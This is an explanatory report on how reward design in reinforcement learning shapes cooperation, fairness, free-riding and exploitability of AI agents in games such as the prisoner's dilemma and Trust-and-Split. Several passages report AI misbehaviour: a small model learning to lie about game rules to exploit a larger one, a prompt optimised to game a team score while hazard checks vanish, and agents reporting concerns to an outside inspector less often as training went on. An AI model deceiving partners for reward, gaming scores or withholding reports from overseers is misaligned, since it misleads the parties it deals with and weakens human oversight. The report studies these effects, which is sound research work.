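# How reward design affects the fairness and cooperation of trained AI systems

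## Rewards, payoffs and the measurement of fairness and cooperation

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does. The system acts, a program turns the result into a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that actions with high rewards become more frequent. Researchers use this method on small neural networks that play simulated games. AI companies also use it on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and software agents, after those models have learned to predict text.

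A growing share of AI systems deal with other parties when they haggle over prices, draw on shared resources, or make agreements they could later break. Training makes a system repeat what earned reward, so the choice of reward affects how it behaves in these dealings. A designer can reward an agent for its own earnings or for the group's, add a penalty for unequal outcomes, or make the whole reward larger or smaller. The designer can also replace game points with people's approval, sometimes using a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Whether any of these choices displaces cooperative tendencies the system already had is a separate, harder question.

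The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the environment determines which actions are possible and what follows from them, while the designer must translate a loosely stated goal into a number. A simulated walking robot, for example, earns points for staying upright and moving forward and loses points for effort. Fairness and promise-keeping are much harder to express as numbers than forward movement. A badly designed reward can lead to reward hacking, in which the system scores well without doing what the designer wanted.

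### How a reward changes behaviour

A trained network holds a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The network's parameters, which may run to billions of numbers, determine those probabilities. Policy-gradient algorithms change the parameters according to how the sampled actions scored. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers a whole family of them, and the simplest, REINFORCE, fits on one line:

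$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$. The gradient, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is the direction in which to move the parameters to make $a$ more likely. The reward is $r$, the step size is $\alpha$, and $b$ is a baseline, often the average reward of recent attempts. The update makes the action more likely when $r-b$ is positive and less likely when it is negative.

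The textbook's reason for subtracting a baseline is that it makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. Subtracting a baseline also makes the effect of a reward depend on what the other attempts earned. An action that earned 3 becomes more common if the other attempts earned 1, but rarer if they earned 5.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) builds this comparison into the procedure. An older and widely used algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from an extra network, usually about as large as the model in training, which learns to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, dropped the extra network. The model answers the same question many times (64 times in that paper), and each answer's advantage is its reward measured against the rest of the group:

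$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four attempts earn rewards of 3, 3, 5 and 5, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 1, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Rewards of 30, 30, 50 and 50 would give the same advantages, because each reward's difference from the mean is divided by the standard deviation. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, so the reasoning, tone and final choice all become more or less likely together. A further term in the objective penalises drift from a frozen earlier copy of the model.

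In games with several turns, two attempts that begin alike soon reach different situations, and resampling from each situation would take too much computation. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, therefore compared whole games. They started a group of games from the same random seed, so that chance events such as the deal of the hands were identical, and used the average result of the other games in the group as each game's baseline.

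### The games

Most experiments on this subject use a handful of games from economics. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Throughout this report, a player gets 5 points for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the traditional names of these payoffs, in the same order, as temptation, reward, punishment and sucker. "Reward" here means a payoff, the points a player receives in the game, and not the number that a training algorithm uses.

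A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate. For example, an agent might receive 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating when its partner cooperates, and 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating when its partner defects. Defecting gives the higher payoff in either case, yet two defectors receive 1 each, while two cooperators would receive 3 each. Suppose the training reward is the agent's own payoff, the game lasts one round, and the agent has so far tried both moves equally often. The baseline, its average payoff, is then 4 against a cooperating partner and 0.5 against a defecting one. Cooperation scores below the baseline in both cases, so the update makes it less likely. Repeating the game can change this calculation, because a partner may respond to defection by defecting in the next round.

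In a public goods game, each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players. The group earns most when everyone contributes everything, but each player earns most by contributing nothing.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing, so a stingy offer is risky.

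In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other must accept the split, so the dictator cannot be giving to avoid rejection.

People are partly selfish and partly cooperative in these games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) collects averages from earlier studies: about 37 per cent cooperation in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, contributions of 37.7 per cent in public goods games, and ultimatum offers of 40 per cent. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-study by Christoph Engel in which people gave away about 28 per cent in the dictator game. The gap between 40 and 28 per cent suggests that ultimatum offers are generous partly because people fear rejection, although the two figures come from different collections of experiments.

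### Payoffs in the prompt and payoffs in training

Experiments with language models use payoffs in two quite different ways, and much of the confusion in this area comes from mixing them up.

A researcher can describe a payoff to a model without using it to train the model. Affonso gave models a prisoner's dilemma prompt that included the 5-3-1-0 payoffs, neutral letters for the moves and the results of earlier rounds, then asked them to choose a move. The models earned and lost nothing, and playing the game did not change them. Across 25 models, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The experiment measures a disposition that each model had before the first round, meaning a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations (the word makes no claim about inner experience). Affonso attributes the spread to the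 companies' training pipelines. That is plausible, but the pipelines differ in so many respects that the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reward.

Prompted experiments are inexpensive and common. Some use language models as stand-ins for human subjects; *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, examines whether small open models remain human-like over repeated rounds. Others vary the stakes. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) scaled the penalties in the prompt by 0.1, 1 and 10. Defection was very frequent at the lowest stakes, but one model, Mistral Large, showed the opposite trend and defected more as the payoffs grew. These results are evidence about how models respond to large and small numbers in a text, not about the effects of large and small rewards.

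Changes to the prompt can change how much a language model gives away in the dictator game. Einwiller and colleagues gave eight models ten neutral wordings of the task and varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation). Most models tended toward an even split, which is well above what people give. But Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", and several models became more generous under a long system prompt borrowed from another company's product. The usual interpretation of the game assumes that the player wants the money, but a language model has no obvious use for it. Einwiller and colleagues list an absence of self-interest among the possible explanations for the even splits, along with training biases and a habit of treating fairness as the safe answer.

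The other way to bring in a payoff is to train on it. Piche and colleagues had language models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the moves labelled A and B, and used the points as the reward in the multi-game version of GRPO described above. Training updates the parameters after each batch of games, so the model's behaviour can change while the prompt stays the same. Only an experiment of this kind can show what a reward does to a system. A prompted experiment shows how a finished model behaves in a dilemma, which matters to anyone about to deploy one. It can also be used as a test before and after training.

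### Measures of cooperation, equality and exploitability

The cooperation rate is the share of moves on which an agent cooperates. It is simple to compute, but it can mislead because it hides when the agent cooperates and depends on the partner. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated on 56 per cent of moves overall but never in the last round, when the partner could no longer retaliate. Tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's previous move, cooperates on every move against a copy of itself but on only the first of ten moves against a partner that always defects.

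Total payoff adds up what all the players received. It captures the size of the gains but not their distribution, so researchers usually report a measure of equality beside it. The standard one uses the Gini coefficient, familiar from statistics on income. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) defines equality for $N$ agents with payoffs $R^1,\dots,R^N$ as one minus that coefficient:

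$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |R^i - R^j|}{2N\sum_{i} R^i}$$

Suppose three agents earn 6, 3 and 0. The gaps between the pairs are 3, 6 and 3, which add up to 12, or 24 counting each pair in both directions. The denominator is 2 × 3 × 9 = 54. The Gini coefficient is therefore 24/54, about 0.44, and equality is 1 − 24/54, about 0.56.

For a single round of the prisoner's dilemma the measures come out as follows.

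| Moves | Payoffs | Cooperation rate | Total payoff | Gini | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 100% | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| One defects | 5 and 0 | 50% | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both defect | 1 and 1 | 0% | 2 | 0 | 1 |

An agent can get a perfect equality score through mutual defection, which leaves everyone equally badly off, and a reward based on equality alone would not penalize this. Total payoff, however, is a weak measure of exploitation, because it falls only from 6 under mutual cooperation to 5 when one player defects and the cooperator gets 0.

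Interpreting an equality score also requires knowing the number of agents. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) describes a value of 0 as the case in which one agent takes everything, but the formula above does not reach 0 when there are few agents. *Trust-ya* (2021), a study of a multiplayer trust game, notes that the Gini coefficient has a maximum of $1 - 1/N$. Total monopoly therefore gives an equality of 0.5 with two agents and 0.2 with five, so a score of 0.6 is poor for a pair but middling for a large group.

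*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) still uses total payoff and the same equality formula, and computes both from the original payoffs even where the experimenters altered the agents' rewards. This is good practice because a score that included the altered rewards would partly measure the alteration. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) applied the approach to prompted language-model agents that harvest a shared, regrowing resource, and added survival time, which is how long the resource stays above the point of collapse. The 2026 study of altruistic and fairness preferences also measures how evenly the agents share the work, since they can earn similar amounts while one of them does all of it.

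Exploitability measures how much a partner can gain at an agent's expense by refusing to cooperate, which none of these figures shows. Over ten rounds against a constant defector, an agent that always cooperates earns 0 while the defector earns 50. A tit-for-tat agent earns 9 and the defector 14. Both agents cooperate fully when paired with copies of themselves, but only the tit-for-tat agent is safe to deploy with unknown partners.

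Piche and colleagues measured cooperation in a game they designed, Trust-and-Split. In each round, two players receive private hands of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. The players exchange messages and then claim coins. If they claim more than are available, the game divides the coins in proportion to their claims. If the winning hand always takes every coin, each player earns about 50 a round on average, because both win equally often over time. Agents trained on the sum of both payoffs learned to play this way and earned 49.9 each when paired with copies of themselves. Agents trained only on their own payoff earned 27.5 each in the same kind of pairing. When the two kinds played each other, the agents trained on the sum earned 17.5 and those trained on their own payoff earned 50.6.

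A player who defects against a cooperator earns only 0.7 points more than under mutual cooperation, but far more than the 27.5 that two defectors earn. The cooperator loses more than 32 points relative to mutual cooperation. A single exploitability figure therefore means little unless the report states the baseline, and it is safer to report the victim's loss alongside the exploiter's gain.

### Two meanings of "fair" and two of "intrinsic"

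The equality formula treats fairness as an even division, but it leaves open whether each round or the whole game should be even. In Trust-and-Split, halving the coins every round looks fair but yields an average of 27.5 each, the same as the greedy agents achieved, while the lopsided arrangement gives both players almost twice as much over the whole game. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) identifies a fundamental weakness of such measures, which is that equality and fairness are different concepts. Someone who did more of the work, or who needs more, may have a fair claim to more.

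In much of the discussion of AI, however, fairness means equal treatment of groups of people, such as women and men or speakers of different dialects. A model that offers every partner 40 per cent in the ultimatum game divides the payoff unevenly but treats all groups alike. If it instead offers 50 per cent to partners with one sort of name and 45 per cent to partners with another, its divisions are all closer to even, but it discriminates between groups. Experiments with games mostly concern the division of payoffs, whereas research on reward models often concerns the treatment of groups, so a good result in one is not evidence about the other.

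"Intrinsic" causes similar trouble. In psychology, a person has intrinsic motivation to do something when they do it for its own sake. Yu and colleagues trace the machine-learning term back to that idea, by way of experiments in which monkeys worked at puzzles without any outside inducement. In machine learning, however, an intrinsic reward is a term that the designer adds inside the agent, on top of the extrinsic reward for the task itself. A common recipe is a weighted sum,

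$$r = \lambda\, r_{\text{int}} + (1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{ext}},$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The added term might pay the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, or for avoiding unequal payoffs. Once the two parts are added together, the update rule treats them alike: $r$ is one number, and an action becomes more likely if that number beats the baseline. By a psychologist's standards, a fairness bonus of this kind is about as extrinsic as an incentive can be, since an outsider chose it and pays it out for specified behaviour. This matters for crowding out, the finding from psychology and economics that paying people for something they already did willingly can leave them less willing once the payment stops. An agent with an "intrinsic" fairness reward is, in that comparison, on the side of the people who are getting paid.

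## Whose payoff the reward counts

The easiest reward to give an agent in a game is its own payoff, since the game already produces that number. A company that deploys a bargaining agent also presumably wants good deals for itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reward leads to defection because an agent earns more in each round by defecting, whatever the other player does.

### Own-payoff reward in the prisoner's dilemma

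Suppose the partner cooperates with probability $q$. With the 5-3-1-0 payoffs, the agent can expect

$$\text{cooperate: } 3q \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } 5q + (1-q) = 1 + 4q$$

so cooperating earns $1+q$ less than defecting. If a single parameter $\theta$ sets the agent's own probability of cooperating, $p$, through the standard S-shaped logistic curve, the policy-gradient update averages out to

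$$\Delta\theta = -\alpha\,p(1-p)(1+q).$$

The quantity after the minus sign is never negative, so each update lowers cooperation on average, whatever the partner does. A cooperative partner speeds up the decline, because the agent can take more from it.

Two agents that learn this way lower each other's payoffs. When both cooperate at the same rate $p$, each earns $1+3p-p^2$ a round, which falls from 3 to 1 as $p$ falls from 1 to 0. Each update improves an agent's payoff against its partner's current behavior, yet both agents end up earning a third of what they would have earned by always cooperating.

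The derivation treats $q$ as fixed, which is correct in a single round because both players move at once, but may not be over many rounds. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that defects once and then cooperates again gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round, when the partner retaliates. If the agent values the next round at a fraction $\gamma$ of the current one, cooperating is better for it whenever $3\gamma > 2$, or $\gamma > 2/3$. Own-payoff reward can therefore produce cooperation, provided the partner already retaliates. When both agents are learning from scratch, neither has such a partner. Standard algorithms also treat the other player as part of a static environment, so they do not account for the partner learning too and adapting to what the agent does.

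### Early results with small networks

Sandholm and Crites (1996) studied the repeated game in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* using Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the long-run payoff of each action. Piche and colleagues cite that work for the finding that small networks trained on their own payoffs tend to end up always defecting.

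The same thing happens with policy gradients. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, described each player by five numbers, its probabilities of cooperating in the opening round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Such a player can play tit-for-tat, so the design allowed cooperation. Each player received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners finished at an average of −1.98 a round, almost exactly the payoff for constant mutual defection.

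Rewarding each agent only for its own payoff has a similar effect on fairness. In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024) trained a proposer and a responder together in the ultimatum game, with 10 dollars to split. Each agent's reward was the money it received. The proposer learned to make unfair offers and the responder learned to accept any offer. This follows from the reward, because the responder gets more by accepting any positive offer than by rejecting it and getting nothing.

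They then replaced the responder with one that imitated the language model GPT-4 in the role of an ordinary person. This responder turned down offers below 20 per cent, and the proposer settled on keeping 8 dollars and offering 2. With a responder modelled on someone who cares a lot about fairness, the proposer offered roughly half. The proposer's reward was its own money in all three versions, and only the responder's readiness to reject low offers changed, so an equal split is not evidence that an agent's reward includes fairness.

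### Language models trained on their own payoffs

Language models might resist the drift seen in small networks that start from random numbers, because they have been trained on a great deal of text about fairness and reciprocity, and their developers have usually trained them to be considerate. Piche and colleagues tested this in a November 2025 paper that they later revised. Besides the repeated prisoner's dilemma and Trust-and-Split, they used a game called Split No-Comm, in which two players divide hats, books and balls without exchanging messages. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, both players see all the values, and at least one kind is worth more to one player than to the other. The rule for excessive claims is the same as in Trust-and-Split, and both players again do best over time if each item goes to whoever values it more.

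The models came from Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each played against itself in ten-round games. When rewarded for their own payoffs, all of them converged on the payoffs of greedy play in all three games. In Split No-Comm they learned to claim the maximum of every item, including items worth little to them. In Trust-and-Split they told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins.

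How much cooperation the models lost during training depended on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model began above the greedy payoff and drifted down to it, which is consistent with training eroding a cooperative tendency. In the two splitting games, only the Qwen models rose above the greedy payoff before collapsing. Llama and Gemma started with low payoffs and went straight to greedy play, which looks to me more like incompetent players learning a greedy strategy than a loss of cooperation.

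One model also learned to deceive when it was rewarded for its own payoff. Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to play Trust-and-Split against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to win at the large one's expense, partly by misstating the rules. In one game it held scissors against rock but claimed that scissors beat rock and that the other player should therefore ask for less. GPT-OSS-120B went along with this. The reward depended on coins won, with no bonus for honesty or penalty for lying, and false statements brought in more coins. GPT-5 Nano, another OpenAI model, also proved exploitable after about 150 steps, though this result comes from a single training run. Both target models date from 2025 and ran at low reasoning effort, so newer models may be harder to fool.

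### Summed reward and its weakness

A designer can instead reward each agent with the total payoff of both. In the prisoner's dilemma the expected totals are

$$\text{cooperate: } 6q + 5(1-q) = 5 + q \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } 5q + 2(1-q) = 2 + 3q$$

and cooperating comes out ahead by $3-2q$. Cooperation still costs the agent $1+q$, but it gives the partner $4-q$, and the summed reward counts both. Since $3-2q$ is positive for every possible $q$, each update now raises cooperation on average.

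The same expression explains why these agents are easy to exploit. The incentive to cooperate is 1 point against a partner who always cooperates and rises to 3 points against one who always defects. Because the reward counts the partner's points as much as the agent's own, being exploited yields a total of 5 and defecting in return yields only 2, so an agent trained on the sum has no reason to retaliate.

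A reward that sums the players' payoffs doesn't depend on how those payoffs are divided. This is why agents trained on it lost so heavily to greedy ones in Trust-and-Split, where they would have earned more by being greedy themselves. A reward with inequity aversion would at least lower the score when payoffs are unequal.

Summed reward also counts only the parties included in the sum. Two rival sellers trained on their joint profit would have an incentive to keep prices high, because their customers' losses are not counted. The method suits agents that belong to one organisation and meet only each other. It is a poor choice for an agent that will deal with strangers, even if that agent scores well when playing against copies of itself.

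### Shaping what the partner learns

Foerster and colleagues took a different route and kept the agent's own payoff as the goal while dropping the assumption of a fixed partner. Their method, called LOLA, makes each agent look one step ahead in the other's learning. Let $V^1$ be the agent's expected payoff, $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ the parameters of the agent and its partner, and $\Delta\theta^2$ the partner's next update. The agent then maximises

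$$V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2) \approx V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2) + (\Delta\theta^2)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

The first term is the ordinary objective. The added term measures how the partner's next update will change the agent's payoff. Because that update depends on the agent's behaviour, the agent can act to steer the partner's learning in a useful direction. Researchers call this opponent shaping.

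Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round, close to the −1 of full cooperation, and their play matched tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time, compared with about 21 per cent for ordinary learners. Each agent cooperated to increase its own payoff, since retaliation teaches a partner to stop defecting. A LOLA agent can also use its influence over a partner's learning to gain an advantage. When paired with an ordinary learner, a LOLA agent earned −1.28 while the learner earned −1.54.

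LOLA needs the partner's parameters or an estimate of them, and it works less well with estimates. In a game where agents could collect coins of their own colour harmlessly or take their partner's coins at the partner's expense, LOLA agents chose their own colour about 80 per cent of the time with exact parameters and about 60 per cent with estimated ones. *COLA* (2022) identifies a deeper inconsistency, which is that each LOLA agent assumes its partner is an ordinary learner even when the partner also uses LOLA. LOLA's computation also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models.

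Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a form of opponent shaping that needs much less computation. They assume the partner tends to choose moves with a high long-run value to itself. If an earlier move by the partner helped the agent, the agent should now act so that the move benefits the partner too, which makes the partner more likely to repeat it. Duque and colleagues proved that existing opponent-shaping methods already do this implicitly.

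In the version that Piche and colleagues built for language models, the number that multiplies the policy gradient in round $t$ is

$$C_t = A_t + \beta\gamma\,B_t \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_k.$$

$A_t$ is the agent's own advantage, which is how much more it earned from round $t$ onwards than in the other games that began from the same random seed. Training on $A_t$ alone is ordinary own-payoff training. $B_t$ is the partner's advantage in the same round, so reinforcing moves with a high $B_t$ helps the partner. The sum adds the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, and recent rounds weigh more because $\gamma$ is below 1. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the whole added term.

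In a made-up round with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the values used for the prisoner's dilemma, the agent makes a move that loses it 1 point and gains its partner 4, so $A_t=-1$ and $B_t=4$. If the agent's only earlier advantage was +2 in the previous round, the sum is 1.8 and the added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 4 × 1.8 = 3.24. The total is +2.24, so the move becomes more likely. If the earlier advantage was −2, the total is −4.24 and the move becomes less likely. The partner's gain counts in favour of a move after rounds that went well for the agent and against it after rounds that went badly, which amounts to conditional cooperation.

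In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents accordingly cooperated with cooperators and with each other. Against a player that always defected, they lost only the opening round before defecting in return. Trust-and-Split gives the fullest comparison with the other rewards.

| Pairing in Trust-and-Split | Payoffs per round |
|---|---|
| Own-payoff with own-payoff | 27.5 and 27.5 |
| Summed reward with summed reward | 49.9 and 49.9 |
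| Summed reward with own-payoff | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 and 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with own-payoff | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with summed reward | 44.9 and 37.1 |

Against greedy agents, Advantage Alignment agents earn just over a point less than two greedy agents earn against each other. With partners who never retaliate, they take more than they leave. The imbalance was larger in Split No-Comm, at about 134 to 103 against a programmed cooperator. These agents reciprocate, but they don't reliably offer an even deal to a partner who doesn't insist on one.

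Piche and colleagues also trained new agents on their own payoff against frozen Advantage Alignment agents. The new agents learned to cooperate because no other strategy earned a higher payoff. As with tit-for-tat, selfish training produces cooperation when the partner already retaliates. A prompt instruction to play tit-for-tat was enough to produce robust cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in the two splitting games.

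The higher payoffs come from the added term. With $\beta$ set to zero, payoffs fell to greedy levels in all three games, and from 2.96 to 1.0 a round in the prisoner's dilemma. But if $\beta$ is too large, the added term outweighs the agent's own payoff, and agents can raise the product of advantages by doing badly themselves.

Training was also unreliable. In Trust-and-Split, 2 of the 8 training runs, which differed only in their random seeds, still ended in greedy play. The average of 41.6 includes those two runs. If they earned the greedy 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. The failed runs eventually produced text that ignored the required format. When Piche and colleagues applied the same prompt and settings to Olmo3 7B Instruct, a model from outside the Qwen family, all three runs broke down after roughly 400 steps and produced malformed output. They had not tuned the settings for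 Olmo, so the method might still work there with more effort. So far, it has succeeded only with Qwen-2.5 models in two-player games. The method also needs the partner's payoffs during training, though not afterwards, and a company will seldom have those for another company's agent.

Designers can also leave the reward alone and change the game. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave prompted language models several aids to cooperation. The two that worked best were contracts under which players pay one another and a mediator that moves on behalf of players who delegate to it. When they simulated a population in which the models with the highest individual payoffs spread, cooperation increased under the aids they tested. With repeated play alone, cooperation dropped sharply once models faced a variety of partners. Tewolde and colleagues did not train the models on these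 payoffs, but the result agrees with the derivation above, in which selection for one's own payoff favours defection only where defection yields the higher payoff.

### Free-riding in teams that share one reward

Developers increasingly train several language-model agents to work on one task, and often reward them all for the team's result. Agents can still free-ride under this arrangement, either because an agent's real incentive is only a share of the team's gain or because the training signal does not reflect which agents did the work.

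Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied the incentive problem with a text game based on the economist Bengt Holmström's theory of teams. An agent can answer a question of its own, worth 0.35 points to it, or pay a fee $k$ to uncover a hazard in another agent's case and post a warning. In the two-player test, with the partner's behaviour scripted, team success is worth 1 point in total and the agent receives a share $\alpha$ of it. Checking for the hazard pays the agent only if

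$$\alpha > 0.35 + k,$$

while the pair as a whole gains as long as $k$ is below 0.65. With a fee of 0.10, an agent whose share is under 0.45 does better for itself by staying silent.

Malenfant put these payoffs in the prompt, so this part of the study measures the dispositions of models that were already trained. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched almost exactly where the formula predicts, never checking just below the boundary and always checking just above it. Two Anthropic models were more willing to help at a loss to themselves. Where checking lost them points, Claude Opus 4.8 still checked in 46.3 per cent of decisions and Fable 5 in 97.9 per cent. Both answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so a model can understand the incentive to free-ride and not act on it. But Fable's willingness to help depended heavily on the set-up. With live partners and the full sequence of checking,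 warning and deciding, it checked in only 5.6 per cent of episodes at a fee of 0.15, and its teams never succeeded.

Noise is the other source of free-riding. Suppose nine agents contribute to a result, their contributions vary independently with equal variance, and each agent receives the total as its reward. Teammates then account for eight ninths of the variance in each agent's reward. An idle agent on a successful team gets the same positive advantage as the agents that did the work. Over enough attempts, this noise averages out and training favors effort, but training may end before that happens. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free-riding as an unaddressed limitation of one method that gives the whole team the same reward.

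Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that training left one agent in a team of two largely idle. The first agent planned the solution to a mathematics problem, the second carried out the steps, and both were trained on whether the final answer was right. To measure each agent's contribution, the researchers blocked the model's access to one step at a time and recorded how much the next step changed. Both agents contributed before training. Afterwards the second agent had much less influence, and often copied or summarised the planner's message or gave a blank response. Accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems fell from 75.0 to 74.4 per cent, a difference of only three problems, so the change in behaviour is better evidence than the change in score.

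Zhang and colleagues attribute part of this to the algorithm, which divided each attempt's contribution to the update by its number of turns. When two attempts earned the same final reward, each turn in the shorter one therefore tended to have more weight in the update, and attempts with an idle agent tended to be short. Removing the division reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, so they added a reward for each step's estimated influence.

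That reward draws on the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint result. It credits each member with the average difference that member makes across every order in which the team could have assembled. Suppose agent A alone solves 40 per cent of problems, B alone solves 20, and together they solve 80. A adds 40 if it comes first and 60 if it joins B, so its credit is 50. B adds 20 or 40 and gets 30. The credits add up to the team's 80, and an agent that never makes a difference gets nothing. The amount of computation grows quickly, because nine agents can form 512 groups and each extra agent doubles the number. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* judges the calculation intractable for teams of industrial size, even with sampling. M-GRPO, described in *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), needs less computation and credits an agent by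 comparing results across different team compositions.

Rewarding contribution only helps if the measure captures useful contribution. Zhang and colleagues' influence score measures how much a step changes what comes next, so a step that misleads a partner can score highly. This is one reason to keep the final result in the reward as well. Malenfant's study shows the opposite danger, in which the team's score improves while the helpful act disappears. He used a program called GEPA to rewrite the prompt of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to raise the game score. Team success rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, but the share of decisions in which the model checked for hazards fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. The hazard had always been the option with the highest visible value, and the optimised prompt relied on this pattern. When Malenfant changed the pattern, success dropped to 12.5 per cent in one version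 and zero in another.

His remedy, CREDIT, replays each situation with and without the check, using pairs of cases that look identical but hide different hazards, and credits the check with the difference it makes. With prompts optimised this way, the models kept checking under all three patterns. Both methods changed the prompts but not the models' parameters, so the result is suggestive for reward design but does not show what training on such credit would do.

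There is also evidence that teams can learn without individual credit. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to act as a whole organisation, with a chief executive and up to eight specialists. They gave every word any of them produced the same collective advantage. The model's average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent, and the share of attempts in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10 per cent towards 60. A time limit made parallel work valuable, and large batches of attempts helped average out the noise. Zarov and colleagues doubt that the method alone would scale to hundreds of agents.

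Helpfulness inside the team did not carry over to other games. Zarov and colleagues tested successive versions of the model in a public goods game, where contributions rose from about half of the endowment to 81 per cent, fell to 31 per cent and ended near half. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed above 90 per cent. In a stag hunt, players choose between a small guaranteed prize and a large one that requires six of the eight players to take a risk. The share who took the risk fell from 98 to 56 per cent. In their written reasoning, the players focused on the danger that others would not join in, and they did not mention self-interest any more often.

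The model also became less likely to involve people outside the team. In a scenario where agents could seize control from a human committee, none did so at any stage of training. Early in training, at least one agent in every run reported a concern to an independent inspector, but from step 100 onwards this happened in at most 7 per cent of runs. Zarov and colleagues suggest this may be because outside reporting was not rewarded. They did not train a model with a different reward for comparison, so this explanation is untested.

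## Adding fairness and altruism to the reward

Designers have tried many rewards between own-payoff reward, which ignores the partner's payoff, and summed reward, which counts it as much as the agent's own. Some add an altruism term, which raises an agent's reward when others do well. Others add a fairness term, which lowers the reward when payoffs are unequal. Both discourage greedy play, but they lead to different behaviour towards a partner who refuses to cooperate.

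### Fairness and altruism in the prisoner's dilemma

Most fairness terms go back to a model of human behaviour that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. It gives each of $N$ players a utility, a number for how much the player values an outcome:

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j-r_i,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i-r_j,0)$$

Here $r_i$ is the player's own payoff, $\alpha$ sets the penalty for being behind others, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for being ahead. Dividing by $N-1$ turns each sum into an average over the other players. Fehr and Schmidt argued that most people mind being behind more than being ahead, so $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) describe the evidence for this as mixed in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*.

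Suppose an agent in the 5-3-1-0 game receives this utility as its reward. If its partner cooperates, the agent gets 3 for cooperating and $5-5\beta$ for defecting, because defecting puts it 5 points ahead. Cooperating is therefore better when $\beta$ exceeds 0.4. If its partner defects, the agent gets $-5\alpha$ for cooperating and 1 for defecting. No inequality penalty can make cooperating better in this case, since mutual defection gives both players the same payoff.

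The direction of training then depends on how often the partner cooperates. If it does so with probability $q$, cooperating earns more when

$$q\,(5\beta-2) > (1-q)(1+5\alpha).$$

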